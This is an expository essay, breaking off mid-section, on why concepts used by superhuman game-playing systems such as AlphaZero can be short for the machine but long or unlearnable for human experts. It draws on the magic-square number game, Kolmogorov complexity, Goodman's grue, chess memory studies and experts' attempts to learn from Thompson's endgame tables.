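# Concepts that are simple for a superhuman system and foreign to human experts

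## What does it mean for a concept to be simple for a machine and foreign to people?

A computer system that outperforms every human at a task may use concepts that no human has. An explanation of its decision could then be short in those concepts but very long, or unusable, in the concepts of human experts. A concept is foreign if a system uses it and no human expert had it before studying the system. Chess is the main test case because its rules are fixed, game results measure strength, and centuries of books and recorded games show what people knew before computers played well.

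A much smaller game shows the basic effect. Two players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9, no number can go twice, and the first to hold three numbers that sum to 15 wins. Waszek (2023), in *Informational equivalence but computational differences*, traces the game to Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, who called it "number scrabble". It is awkward to play. Someone who holds 2 and 6 has to work out that 7 would win, check that 7 is still free, and do the same sums for the opponent. Now write the numbers in a square:

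    8  1  6
    3  5  7
    4  9  2

Every row, every column and both diagonals sum to 15. *Game of Fifteen*, a University of Kentucky teaching note, points out in its proof that no other three different numbers from 1 to 9 do. Picking a number is therefore the same as marking a cell, and three numbers that sum to 15 form a line, so the game is noughts and crosses. The player with 2 and 6 holds two ends of the right-hand column and can see the gap between them. A player who holds 2, 4 and 6, with 7 and 9 still free, has two ways to win, and the opponent can block only one. On the square, this player holds three corners with two open edges between them, a trap most children know.

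Zhang (1993), in *The Interaction between Perceptual and Cognitive Processes*, measured how much the form of the game matters. Eighty students played one of four versions, 20 to each: lines, numbers, and two versions in which three circles win if they share a shape or a colour. They had 50 games in which to reach ten draws in a row against a computer that never lost. In the number version, the computer always opened with an even number, and students could draw by taking 5, then any other odd number, then blocking. The same strategy worked in the other versions, with equivalent moves in place of the numbers. Students with the number version did far worse than students with the lines. They tended to pick a large number first, perhaps because a 9 seems to get to 15 sooner, and they chose 5 about as often as they would have by chance.

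The winning advice can be stated briefly in numbers, as "five, then odd, then block", with no unfamiliar words. But nothing about adding up to 15 suggests that it matters whether a number is odd or even. On the square, the division is easy to see, because 5 is the centre and lies on four lines, the even numbers are corners and lie on three, and the remaining odd numbers are sides and lie on two.

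Everybody has played noughts and crosses before, but Zhang's second experiment gives decent evidence that this familiarity was not the main cause of the difference in difficulty. It had 15 students per version and a computer that opened with 5. This time the unfamiliar colour and shape versions were about as easy as the lines, and the number version was still the hardest. A modest advantage from familiarity could easily go undetected with groups of 15.

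Players could also draw every time without having the concept. In *Isomorphic Representations Lead to the Discovery of Different Forms*, Zhang, Johnson and Wang (1998) had 90 students write down their strategies as they played. Many more of those with the number version got their ten draws by repeating one fixed sequence of moves, and nothing in their notes suggested they knew that any other even number would have worked as well.

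Simon called two representations informationally equivalent if a mechanical procedure can turn each into the other. They may still differ computationally, because a task can be quicker with one than with the other. Waszek argues that computational comparisons make sense only relative to a particular way of using the representations. The square helps someone who can spot a straight line at a glance, but it doesn't help a program that stores the eight winning triples as a list. Whether a concept is simple therefore depends on who or what is using it, and a concept that is simple for a machine need not be simple for a person.

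### Concepts, ontologies and activations

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), the main study of foreign concepts in chess, defines a concept as a "unit of knowledge". It is knowledge because it helps with some task, and a unit because it contains nothing irrelevant. This is one of several definitions in the literature, and another, a high-level feature that people can understand, excludes foreign concepts. In the paper's example, someone who has grasped the concept of a beak can pick out beaks on birds they have never seen before. This suggests testing a concept by teaching it to another agent, either a person or a program, and checking whether that agent gets better at a task. The test doesn't require anyone to put the concept into words.

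An agent's ontology is the stock of concepts in which it describes its domain. Memory experiments suggest what a chess expert's ontology contains. In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon (1996) recounts how the psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed players a position from a real game for about five seconds and then asked them to rebuild it. Masters replaced 20 or more pieces almost without error, while weak players placed hardly any correctly. When the same number of pieces were scattered at random, the masters did barely better than the weak players, so they had no special gift for remembering boards. On Simon's reading, they stored relations among pieces, such as a king sheltered in a familiar way or a pawn that one knight attacks and another defends. Simon wrote down one position from memory in about ten such statements. Random boards contain few of these relations, so a master has to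 describe them piece by piece like anybody else.

A machine's ontology is harder to identify. AlphaZero, the chess program that Schut and colleagues studied, relies on a neural network, a stack of layers that each turn one list of numbers into another. The numbers that the inner layers compute for a chess position are called activations. One late layer has 16,384 of them, and none is labeled.

A concept vector is a direction in the space of these activations that researchers take to stand for a concept. In practice it is a list v with one entry for each activation. Write z for the activations of a position, multiply each entry of v by the matching entry of z, and add up the results:

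v · z = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + … + vₙzₙ

A higher sum is supposed to mean that the position contains more of the concept. A vector for "the king is in danger" should give high sums for positions with an exposed king and low sums for quiet ones. Any list of 16,384 numbers defines a direction, so we need evidence that a vector represents a concept before treating it as one. The approach also assumes that networks encode concepts along straight directions. Schut and colleagues call this a strong assumption with a surprising amount of empirical support, and they accept that the approach may miss concepts encoded in other ways.

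### What only the machine knows

Schut and colleagues write H for human knowledge and M for machine knowledge, counting both concepts and the abilities they bring. M∩H is the knowledge that people and machines share, H−M is unique to people, and M−H, where foreign concepts belong, is unique to machines. Schut and colleagues think most research on interpreting neural networks has looked only at the overlap, trying to fit whatever the machine does into concepts that people already had.

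Once players have studied a machine's idea and learned to use it, the idea becomes part of H, so whether a concept is foreign depends on the date.

A machine can also play far better than people without having any concepts in M−H. Early chess engines used human knowledge about what makes a position good, and they won because they examined orders of magnitude more continuations than a person can. An accurate explanation of why such an engine chose a move is a huge list of variations, which contains no new ideas, just more work than a person has time for.

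A system that combines known ideas in ways people do not is more interesting. Every club player has seen a piece given up for an attack, but it may not occur to any of them to give one up for space on the other side of the board when no attack is in sight. A system may also rely on an entirely new concept. Schut and colleagues set raw computation aside and count both new combinations and new concepts as superhuman knowledge. That seems sensible, since there is no sharp line between the two. The trap with two open edges, for example, is just two threats at once, but players call it a fork and treat it as one thing because it comes up so often.

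The most famous candidate for M−H comes from Go. In the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played move 37 as a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally against an opposing one, on the fifth line from the edge. Players learn to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) includes recollections from two DeepMind researchers. David Silver, who was at the match in Seoul, recalls Go players wondering whether the operator had made a mistake. Marc Lanctot, who was watching in London, recalls that a colleague commenting on the game stopped talking for a moment, and that people in the room then spent an hour or two guessing at the plan behind the move.

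Move 37 alone is not enough to show that AlphaGo had knowledge people lacked, though Schut and colleagues cite it as a prominent example of machine-only knowledge and Dharna and colleagues also treat it as new knowledge. The surprise it caused reflects what the people watching expected. AlphaGo might have played the move because its search found that it worked in that particular position, or because it combined an ordinary shoulder hit with ordinary ideas about the centre of the board. It might also have had a concept of its own, in which case the same idea should turn up in other positions that call for it.

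Silver's account of AlphaGo Zero, a later program, is better evidence. During 40 days of training, it rediscovered the corner sequences that human players had refined over many centuries. It then dropped some of them in favour of sequences that nobody knew, which are now standard in top-level play. These sequences recur from game to game, and people can learn and use them. But a player can copy a sequence without understanding the idea behind it, much as the students did with the number game.

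### AlphaZero and the chess it plays

AlphaZero applies the same approach to chess. It starts with the rules and a network of random numbers, and it learns by playing against itself, without any human games. For any position, the network gives a probability for each legal move, which helps select the moves to examine, and a number that estimates how the game will end.

A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search then uses these outputs. Starting from the current position, it follows moves that the network rates highly or that have led to good results so far, with some allowance for moves it has hardly tried. When it reaches a position not yet in the tree, it uses the network's estimate of the outcome to update every position on the way there. After many passes, AlphaZero uses the number of visits to each move to choose which one to play. Training then adjusts the network so that its move suggestions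 better match how often the search visited each move, and its outcome estimates better match how the games ended. The improved network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats over millions of games.

Training blurs the distinction between computation and knowledge. It teaches AlphaZero's network to produce, without a long search, answers similar to those the search worked out in earlier games. If AlphaZero has concepts foreign to people, they probably arose this way, as summaries of calculations that repeatedly proved useful. Nothing in the process pushes these summaries towards human concepts, except that AlphaZero and people play the same game.

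Chess players measure strength by Elo rating, a number computed from results. If one player is rated d points above another, the formula predicts an average score per game, counting a draw as half a point, of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

An Elo lead of 75 points, the gap between two versions of AlphaZero that Schut and colleagues compared, predicts a score of about 0.61, and a lead of 400 points predicts about 0.91. The rating depends only on results, so it can show that a program is superhuman but not whether speed or ideas made it so.

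The later examples require only a little knowledge of chess. The aim is checkmate, an attack on the enemy king that it cannot escape. Players count material in points: a pawn is worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and the queen 9. Beginners learn not to give up more points than they get back, so a queen (9 points) for a knight and a bishop (6 points) is a bad trade. They also learn to keep their own king safe, usually behind a row of pawns, and to think hard before moving those pawns. A sacrifice deliberately breaks the rule about material. Most sacrifices are tactical and force a gain within a few moves. A strategic sacrifice brings only a better position, and it is hard to judge because the position's value may take a long time to show. These rules of thumb belong to H, and AlphaZero never received any of them.

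### Finding, learning and checking

If we suspect that a system has a foreign concept, we can ask whether researchers can find it, whether people can learn it, and whether anyone can check claims that use it. These are separate questions, and a yes to one settles little about the others. Researchers might find a vector that reliably improves another program's play but that no grandmaster can understand. People might start choosing the machine's moves after seeing enough examples, but still be unable to say what the examples have in common, or have learned only to look for strange moves.

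Checking sometimes requires no understanding. Someone who has never seen the magic square can go through all 84 ways of choosing three numbers from 1 to 9 and confirm that exactly eight of them sum to 15. A computer can check chess positions just as exhaustively when only a handful of pieces remain, but not when the board is full. On a full board, a strong engine can give good evidence that a move is sound, but that evidence doesn't establish whether the move is sound because of some concept c.

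## Why can the same explanation be short in one vocabulary and long in another?

The number game and noughts and crosses have the same winning lines, but the lines are obvious in only one of the two notations. Kolmogorov complexity is the best-known attempt to measure how simple a thing is regardless of notation. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each came up with it in the 1960s.

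The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Write the object as a string x of zeros and ones, and choose a universal programming language U, meaning one in which a programmer can write any program at all. If |p| is the length of a program p in bits, then

K_U(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

In *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, Bédard (2025) imagines that Alice wants to send Bob the first ten billion digits of π. At four bits per digit, that takes 40 billion bits, and statistical compression wouldn't save much because every digit appears about equally often. But she can send a one-line formula, 4 × (1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …), and have Bob's computer calculate the digits, so the string has very low complexity despite its length.

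The definition mentions a language, so the complexity of x could change with the language. The invariance theorem limits the change. For any two universal languages U and V, there is a constant c such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every x

Suppose we have the shortest Python program that outputs x and want a LISP program that does the same. We can write a Python interpreter in LISP and put it in front of the Python program. The result is longer than the original only by the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every x. We can do the same in the other direction, so the shortest programs in the two languages differ in length by at most c, the length of the longer interpreter. For an object that needs billions of bits, an interpreter of a few thousand bits hardly matters, which is why people speak of "the" Kolmogorov complexity of an object.

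### The cost of translation

The constant doesn't depend on the object being described, but it can be very large. An explanation of a single chess move is short, so the constant can exceed the length of the explanation.

*Solomonoff induction* (2026), a survey of a theory of prediction related to Kolmogorov complexity, explains that for any two fixed languages, the difference in complexity per bit approaches zero as strings get longer. But if we fix the string first and then choose the languages, the difference can be any size. The second case applies to someone reading a machine's explanation, because they have one particular explanation and want to know how long it is in their own terms.

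It is easy to design a language in which a given string is simple. Delahaye and Zenil (2008), in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity*, describe how to do this for a string that needs a long program in some language. A second language can be identical except that one very short program now runs the long one. The second language is still universal, but the string's complexity is now built into the language and no longer counts toward the length of the program. A similar change can reverse the order of two strings, so that the simpler one becomes the more complex.

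Kolmogorov knew that the constant was arbitrary. *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004) quotes a passage in which he expected "reasonable" languages to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, so that the complexity of *War and Peace* would be more or less well defined. That is plausible for languages that people design to be compact. But if we add everything that a trained network computes from a chess position to a programming language as ready-made words, the obvious translation back into ordinary terms contains the network itself. A network of ten million numbers at 16 bits each takes 160 million bits, while the plain text of *War and Peace* takes roughly 25 million, so a constant of that size would be larger than the whole book.

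*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), which defends the theory of universal induction, concedes that the choice of language matters for short strings. It recommends putting prior knowledge, up to all of science, in front of the string so that it is no longer short. This should work when the prior knowledge contains whatever makes the string simple. Centuries of chess books would be enough to make a fork simple to describe, but not a foreign concept, which by definition no expert had when writing them.

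A better reason for optimism is that languages not designed to make a particular explanation short may still give similar rankings of what is simple. Delahaye and Zenil ran all 4,096 Turing machines of a very small type and all 256 of the simplest cellular automata, which are rows of cells that update according to their neighbours. They counted how often each three-bit string came out, on the theory that simple strings come out more often. Once they grouped strings that are mirror images of each other or differ only by swapping 0 and 1, the two rankings matched. Some researchers also report that separately trained networks converge on similar representations. Still, with only eight three-bit strings, the rankings had little room to differ, and a match between two kinds of tiny machine is weak evidence about a grandmaster and a large network.

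### Twenty layers of definition

Suppose that a system has 20 concepts, each of which is two uses of the one below. At the bottom is a primitive term p, something both sides understand, such as a fact about a piece and a square. With "+" for some fixed way of putting two things together, the vocabulary is

c₁ = p + p
c₂ = c₁ + c₁
…
c₂₀ = c₁₉ + c₁₉

The two uses in a definition can refer to different pieces or squares, so the top concept need not be one fact repeated.

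For anyone who has this vocabulary, c₂₀ is one word. A learner who knows only p needs 20 trivial definitions to reach it. Each new layer adds one short definition, but it doubles the length of the statement when the intermediate concepts have no names. At ten layers, the statement has 1,024 primitive terms, which a patient person could still read. At twenty, it has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576, which would take 12 days to read aloud nonstop at one term per second.

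The complexity of the million-term statement is low, because a program can include the 20 definitions. To describe the owner's position, we need conditional complexity. K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when the computer already has y. Let y be the vocabulary and x the explanation. Up to a small logarithmic term, Bédard shows that

K(x, y) = K(y) + K(x | y)

A learner who starts from nothing and wants both needs the information measured by both terms on the right. The owner already has the first part and needs only the second. People are in the owner's position whenever they talk to someone with similar experience. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) gives the example of the word "horse". A one-line dictionary entry is enough to convey it from English to Chinese, because speakers of both languages have seen horses. In a culture without horses, the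 speaker has to describe the animal's anatomy and behaviour and contrast it with other animals.

Some concepts have no such course of lessons. A concept that divides 1,000 chess positions into yes and no without any pattern amounts to a string of 1,000 bits. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such strings and fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one concept in 1,024 has a description more than ten bits shorter than the list. This is true in every language, although which concepts have those shorter descriptions depends on the language.

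A system could use a single internal signal for a patternless concept as easily as for c₂₀, but a student who has memorised 900 of the patternless concept's cases knows nothing about the other 100. When people fail to learn a machine's concept, the reason may be that nobody has given them the intermediate definitions, or that none exist. We can't tell which from the failure alone. But if a student improves on cases they haven't seen, the concept has some pattern to learn.

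### When a new vocabulary pays for itself

A vocabulary must be learned before it can shorten explanations. If it takes D bits to define, it reduces the total length only once it has saved more than D bits across the explanations that use it. For example, a vocabulary that takes 50,000 bits to define and makes each explanation 500 bits shorter will have saved as many bits as its definition took after 100 explanations.

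Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, give the general version for adding one concept π to a vocabulary:

L(π) + Σ L′(f) < Σ L(f)

Here L is length in the old vocabulary, L′ is length in the enlarged one, and the sums run over a family of tasks f, because almost any label shortens the description of the one thing it labels. In the 20-layer example, each definition takes three words, a name and its two parts. Someone who needs only c₂ can write four primitive terms each time, or write two definitions in six words and then use one word each time. Both methods take eight words for two uses, and the definitions save words from the third use on. For c₂₀, the definitions take 60 words and save words from the first use.

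Cao and Yang mention DreamCoder, a program that grows its vocabulary in this way. It solves programming tasks, turns recurring fragments into library functions, and uses the larger library on the next tasks. They also point out that, with a limited search budget, the new vocabulary can make some solutions reachable that weren't before, a benefit the sum can miss.

Whether a concept is worth learning also depends on how often it will be needed. AlphaZero trained on millions of games, while a professional may play a few thousand serious games in a lifetime. A concept that matters in one game out of 10,000 could easily be worth learning for AlphaZero but not for a grandmaster, even one who could learn it.

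The rule also treats every bit alike, which is wrong for people. Fifty thousand bits is about a thousand words of English. A player can read that in five minutes but might take months to recognise the concept at the board.

### Short to state, long to apply

The rule "Search 40 moves ahead and play the best one" is short and uses familiar words, but nobody can follow it. If each side has about 30 legal moves at every turn, looking 40 turns ahead means examining about 10⁵⁹ lines of play.

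Alice's message to Bob has the same defect. Her series for π converges so slowly that she needs roughly a 1 followed by ten billion zeros terms to get ten billion correct digits. Bob's computer will never finish if it simply adds up the terms, but it would finish if it ran a slightly longer program with a better formula.

In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure of this kind of work, which he called logical depth. One common version is the shortest running time among programs that output x and are at most s bits longer than the shortest:

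depth_s(x) = min { time(p) : U(p) = x and |p| ≤ K_U(x) + s }

The allowance s covers cases like Alice's, in which a few more bits save an enormous amount of time. A string of a million zeros is shallow, because a short program prints it quickly. A patternless string is also shallow, despite having the highest possible complexity, because its shortest program more or less copies it out. Deep objects have short descriptions that take a long time to unpack. Perfect chess is probably one of them. A short program could contain the rules and an instruction to search every continuation to the end, but nobody knows how to run anything like it in a reasonable time.

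Other measures combine length and time in a single number. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff mention Levin complexity, which adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. Running for 10⁵⁹ steps then adds only about 196 bits, or some 25 letters of text, so this measure penalizes slow rules far too little if the user is a person. Cao and Yang's method is closer to what a person needs. They set a limit on search and count a solution as infinitely long if no search within that limit finds it. For people the limit is low, and research on teaching with machine-made rules calls the limits on an explanation's size and on the work of applying it the cognitive window.

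Depth also changes the calculation about the 160-million-bit network. AlphaZero used no human games, so a program containing the rules, the training procedure and the starting random numbers could in principle regenerate the network. That program could be far shorter than the network, so the translation constant might be fairly small. But running the translation means repeating the training, which would produce the same 160 million bits that we couldn't read before. A small constant in the invariance theorem is therefore no evidence that people can understand the machine's vocabulary.

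### Grue and natural properties

In a 1955 book, the philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated the problem of vocabulary with an invented word, "grue", for things that are either green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. The two descriptions fit the evidence equally well, but they lead to different predictions about the next emerald.

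Whether green or grue is simpler to define depends on the words a speaker starts with. For an English speaker, grue takes longer to define: it describes things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Goodman added a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue and already observed, or green and not yet observed. Someone who grew up with grue and bleen would find green more complicated, because they would have to define it as "grue if already observed, otherwise bleen".

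Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, makes the same argument about programs. In Python, the program that prints zeros forever is shorter than the one that prints ten zeros and then ones. In a "gruesome" universal language, with different basic operations, the second program is shorter. Defenders of Kolmogorov complexity reply that predictors built on different languages come to agree as data accumulate. Neth objects that this result holds for ideal predictors that no computer can run, and that the computable approximations, which are all that people and machines can use, do not always converge.

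If Goodman is right, the form of a description can't settle how simple the thing described is, and simplicity always depends on the vocabulary. Goodman preferred green because it is entrenched, meaning that people have often used it in successful predictions. A foreign concept has no such record among people but may have an excellent one inside the machine, so it isn't clear which record should count.

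David Lewis thought that some properties are more natural than others, so some vocabularies fit the world itself better. In *Naturalness*, Dorr and Hawthorne give the example of being negatively charged, which Lewis would call much more natural than being either negatively charged or part of a spoon. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, Lewis held that one property is more natural than another if its definition in terms of perfectly natural properties is shorter and less complex.

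Lewis needed a privileged language for his theory of scientific laws. On that theory, as *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* explains, the laws are the generalisations that are strongest and simplest to state in the privileged language. Without such a language, anyone could make any theory simple, however complicated it was, by inventing a predicate F that applies to all and only the things in worlds where the theory is true. The theory then becomes "everything is F". This hides all the complexity in one word, as Delahaye and Zenil's rigged language does.

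Lewis's view would make simplicity objective, but simplicity would still be length in a vocabulary, one fixed by the world rather than by us. Many philosophers reject naturalness altogether. Even if they are wrong, it offers little help with foreign concepts. The closest thing to a privileged vocabulary for chess is the language of the rules, with its pieces, squares and legal moves. A human concept such as a safe king is already long and messy in those terms, and a machine's concept would not necessarily be longer. If we allowed no intermediate names, c₂₀, with its million primitive terms, would count as extremely unnatural, however useful it was.

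### What people find simple

Experiments can test which vocabulary people bring to a new concept. In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000), the psychologist Jacob Feldman tested whether people find a concept harder when its shortest logical formula is longer. He used 41 logically different types of concept and artificial objects with three or four features, each with two values. Learners saw the objects sorted into members and non-members, then classified them from memory. Difficulty rose roughly in proportion to the number of features mentioned in the shortest formula built from "and", "or" and "not".

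Formula length didn't fully account for how well people did. Swapping a concept's members and non-members leaves the length of its shortest formula unchanged, but people did better when the members were the smaller group.

Feldman's measure also depends on those three logical words. With "and", "or" and "not", the shortest formula for "an odd number of the three features is present" mentions features ten times. If we add "either but not both" as a basic word, three mentions are enough, and the concept should be fairly easy. But in the 1961 experiments by Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins, it was the hardest of the six types they compared. So the results reflect the learners' vocabulary as well as the formula's length. People don't seem to treat "either but not both" as a basic word in tasks like these. A circuit designer, who uses that operation every day, might do better.

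People learned the tiny concepts in these experiments within minutes. The best evidence about a vocabulary that takes years to build comes from chess. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon tried to find out where one unit of a player's vocabulary ends and the next begins. They compared a master, a strong amateur and a beginner on two tasks. One was de Groot's five-second memory test. In the other, the players copied a position onto a second board while the original stayed in view, and Chase and Simon recorded when the players glanced back at it.

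The players put pieces down in bursts. Pieces placed within about two seconds of each other tended to be related. For example, one defended another, or they stood side by side and had the same colour. Pieces placed after longer pauses had few such relations to the ones before them. Chase and Simon took each burst to be one remembered unit, or chunk. After one look at a middlegame position, the master replaced about 16 pieces, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. The master's chunks were larger, and he recalled more of them.

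The 1973 study had only three players, but when Fernand Gobet and Simon repeated the experiments on a computer in 1998, they found much the same link between pauses and the chess relations among pieces. Their masters used considerably larger chunks than the 1973 master, so the original study probably underestimated how much an expert can pack into one unit.

Simon and Kevin Gilmartin estimated in 1973 that a master knows somewhere between 10,000 and 100,000 such patterns. These patterns are the D that human experts have already learned over many years of practice, and they let one master explain a plan to another in a sentence. A machine's concept that combines a few of these patterns in a new way would add very little to D. If a concept rested on 20 unfamiliar layers, an expert would have to learn all 20 first, even if each were easy.

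## What happened when experts tried to learn from perfect chess endgame tables?

When only a few pieces are left on a chessboard, a computer can work out the outcome and best moves for every possible position and store them in an endgame table. Complete tables now exist for every ending with up to seven pieces. A computer can use a table to play that ending perfectly, and an expert can look up as many positions as they like. From the late 1970s, tables by Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories gave experts an early chance to turn a machine's superhuman play into ideas they could use themselves.

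### Working backwards from checkmate

To build a table, a program first lists every legal arrangement of the pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move. Suppose White is the stronger side. The program marks all the positions in which Black is already checkmated. It then finds every position where White can checkmate in one move and marks it as won in one. Next it finds the positions where every legal move by Black leads to a position that is won in one. Black can't escape from these, so any position from which White can reach one of them is won in two at most. The program keeps working backward in this way until a pass through the list finds nothing new. White can't force a win from the positions that are left.

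King and queen against king is a small example. Players name squares by a letter for the column and a number for the row. With the black king on g8, the white king on g6 and the white queen on g7, Black is checkmated. If the queen is on b7 instead and it is White's turn, White wins in one move. If the queen is on b7, the black king is on h8 and it is Black's turn, the king's only legal move is to g8. The queen then gives mate, so this position is also lost for Black.

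Write d(p) for the number of moves White still needs from a won position p if both sides play perfectly. Then

d(p) = 0 if Black is checkmated
d(p) = 1 + min d(p′) if White is to move
d(p) = max d(p′) if Black is to move

where p′ runs over the positions one legal move away, and White considers only those that are still won. Some tables stop counting earlier, at a capture that leaves a simpler won ending.

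White's whole strategy is then to play a move that keeps the shortest win, and Black's is to hold out as long as possible. These instructions use only familiar words, and unlike the rule about searching 40 moves ahead, they are easy to follow, because anyone with the table can look up the move. But someone could look up a thousand moves without learning the reason for any of them. If a bishop stood one square over, the best move could be completely different, and nothing in the table connects the two positions.

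### Queen against rook

In 1977, Thompson brought an endgame table to a conference in Toronto. It covered king and queen against king and rook, with about four million positions. The side with the queen wins from all but a few special starting positions, and masters could normally count on beating any human defender. According to Michie and Johnston (1984) in *The Creative Computer*, Thompson invited two International Masters to play the queen's side against the table: Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion. They tried many times and could not win, although every position they faced was winning.

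The table's defence looked bizarre to Berliner and Day. Players learn never to separate the rook from its king, because the rook needs protection from the queen. The table's moves separated them repeatedly, whenever that delayed defeat the longest. Berliner and Day wanted to know the strategy behind this, but the only answer to any such question was "It's in the table."

The two masters' knowledge had been good enough against human defenders, who kept the king and rook together, but it failed against a defender that separated them. The masters had no chance to study the table before they played, so their failure is weak evidence of what an expert could learn from it with time.

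### Roycroft and the two bishops

John Roycroft, a British authority on chess endings, studied a table that Thompson computed in 1983 for king and two bishops against king and knight. The table covers about 250 million positions, and looking at each for one second would take nearly eight years. It showed that the bishops generally win, though they can need up to 66 moves. Players had long thought this ending was a draw, because the defender could shelter the king and knight in a certain formation near a corner.

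Roycroft studied the ending privately for months and then tried to win ten test positions. He won eight and abandoned the other two after 70 and 69 moves. He scored only 38% for move efficiency.

He divided the win into five phases. Broadly, White has to force the defenders out of their old shelter, keep them from setting it up again in another corner, and then trap the knight or give mate. One phase, roughly 23 moves long, wasn't in any book. Phases help a player by giving the next goal, but 23 moves is a long way to play without smaller goals. The earlier example of 20 layers of definition had the same difficulty, because a learner given only the top layer can't do much with it.

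Michie's laboratory had set up the experiment, and in a second part of it Roycroft had free access to the table. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) wrote in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* that he could not master the entire ending but had achieved "at least partial mastery". Later accounts describe his success as limited.

Eight wins out of ten is consistent with that verdict, because the score counts wins however slow they were. In ordinary play, a defender can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, and the test evidently went on past that point. Mastery would mean winning from any won position at a reasonable pace and knowing what to do in each phase. Someone who can keep an advantage without always making progress would win many positions slowly and give up on a few, as Roycroft did.

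The score is also very uncertain. Even if we treat the ten positions as independent trials, eight wins are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. And because the wins all came from one unusually dedicated man, we can't generalize from them to other experts.

Roycroft had earlier mastered rook against knight, so he could learn an ending to a high standard. Rook against knight has one fewer piece, its longest wins take 27 moves instead of 66, and players have analysed it since the Middle Ages. All three differences make it easier to learn, but we can't tell from one person and two endings which mattered most.

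Michie and Hayes-Michie then turned to an ending they expected to be even harder, two bishops against a queen. They sent 13 grandmasters one of the longest wins in the table and asked them to break it into phases. Only three replied, and all three asked that nobody make public use of their comments. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the problem's complexity had awed the grandmasters, but the ten who didn't reply may have had other reasons, such as being busy.

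The grandmaster John Nunn had a more productive approach. For *Secrets of Pawnless Endings* (1994), he studied a range of Thompson's tables and presented his findings in a form familiar to players, with typical positions, recurring ideas and common mistakes. The book is decent evidence that a strong player can get usable knowledge out of a table. But Nunn could choose positions that have an explanation, and the book doesn't measure how well its readers play afterwards.

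### The human window

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, thought the trouble in Toronto came from how Thompson's program stored its knowledge. In a 1977 report that van Emden and Vellino quote in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, he complained, "The program has no conceptual interface." It contained nothing like a goal or a theme, so it couldn't have given Berliner and Day a message that White must now drive the enemy king to the edge of the board.

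Michie and Johnston place programs on a scale from tables, which need a great deal of memory and hardly any calculation, to programs that contain little more than the rules and look ahead through huge numbers of continuations. A table gives a person too little information to explain a move, while a look-ahead program gives far too much, perhaps a tree of a hundred million positions. Michie used the term "human window" for the narrow band between these extremes where both the memory and the calculation are on a human scale.

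Van Emden and Vellino place a program in the window if a person can both understand why it works and carry it out. A person can understand the rules of chess plus an instruction to search to the end, but can't carry out the search. A table could be printed like a telephone directory, and anyone could look up the move, but they could do so without knowing what it was for, so a table fails the requirement of understanding. The cognitive window mentioned earlier applies much the same idea to learners.

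Memorising the table would not solve this problem. White never has more than 34 legal moves with a king and two bishops, so six bits are enough to identify a move, and the best moves for 250 million positions take up 1.5 billion bits. Michie and Johnston estimated that a person takes in about 30 bits of information per second. At that rate, reading the moves would take about 19 months without sleep, and the reader would still not know why any of them was good.

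There are two ways to move a program towards the window. A programmer can start from the table, collect all the positions with the same best move, and look for features they share, so that one rule replaces many entries. Or an expert can start from the rules of chess and split the ending into smaller games, each with its own goal, such as confining the enemy king to a smaller part of the board. Reaching the next goal requires a much shorter search than reaching checkmate.

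Van Emden and Vellino argue that these two routes meet for queen against rook, so that this ending has a human window. They argue from the structure of the programs and don't test the claim on people. The claim is plausible for this ending because masters already knew how to describe it. The bishops' 23 moves are a harder case because nobody had any goals that would divide them into stages.

Michie wanted programmers to keep their programs within the window of what people can understand, even if the programs performed worse. *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning* (Michie, 1982) treats intelligibility to the user as a goal of machine learning in its own right, alongside making information more accurate, more plentiful or cheaper. Michie and Johnston write that programmers must sacrifice performance for transparency, and can afford to because machines keep getting cheaper and people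 do not. Michie later proposed a stricter test of machine learning, in which people must perform better after studying what the machine learned.

Van Emden and Vellino are more optimistic about cost. If memory and processing are both expensive, the cheapest program that plays the ending lies between the two extremes, so using concepts saves money. They admit that this holds only in an idealised market. Even the cheapest real computers can store the whole queen-against-rook table, so nobody has to look for concepts to save memory. A table for full chess would take roughly 10³⁹ gigabytes by their estimate, so every practical program has to compress its knowledge somehow, though not necessarily into a form that people can read.

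Michie was worried about more than chess, and a favourite example of his was a Dutch steel mill that Hoogovens automated in the 1970s. The operators were supposed to step in when the control system went wrong, but they couldn't understand what it was doing. They intervened late and sometimes left their posts, and output fell below that of older plants. The mill is a good example of people failing to supervise a system they don't understand, but it is weaker evidence about foreign concepts because the new design also enclosed the steel strip, so the operators couldn't see it.

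### Slower wins that people can follow

In Slovenia, Matej Guid, Martin Možina, Aleksander Sadikov and Ivan Bratko tried to build a program inside the human window for king, bishop and knight against a lone king. White can force a win in this ending, but it is notoriously difficult. Mate can be forced only in a corner of the bishop's colour, and a sensible defender heads for one of the other two corners.

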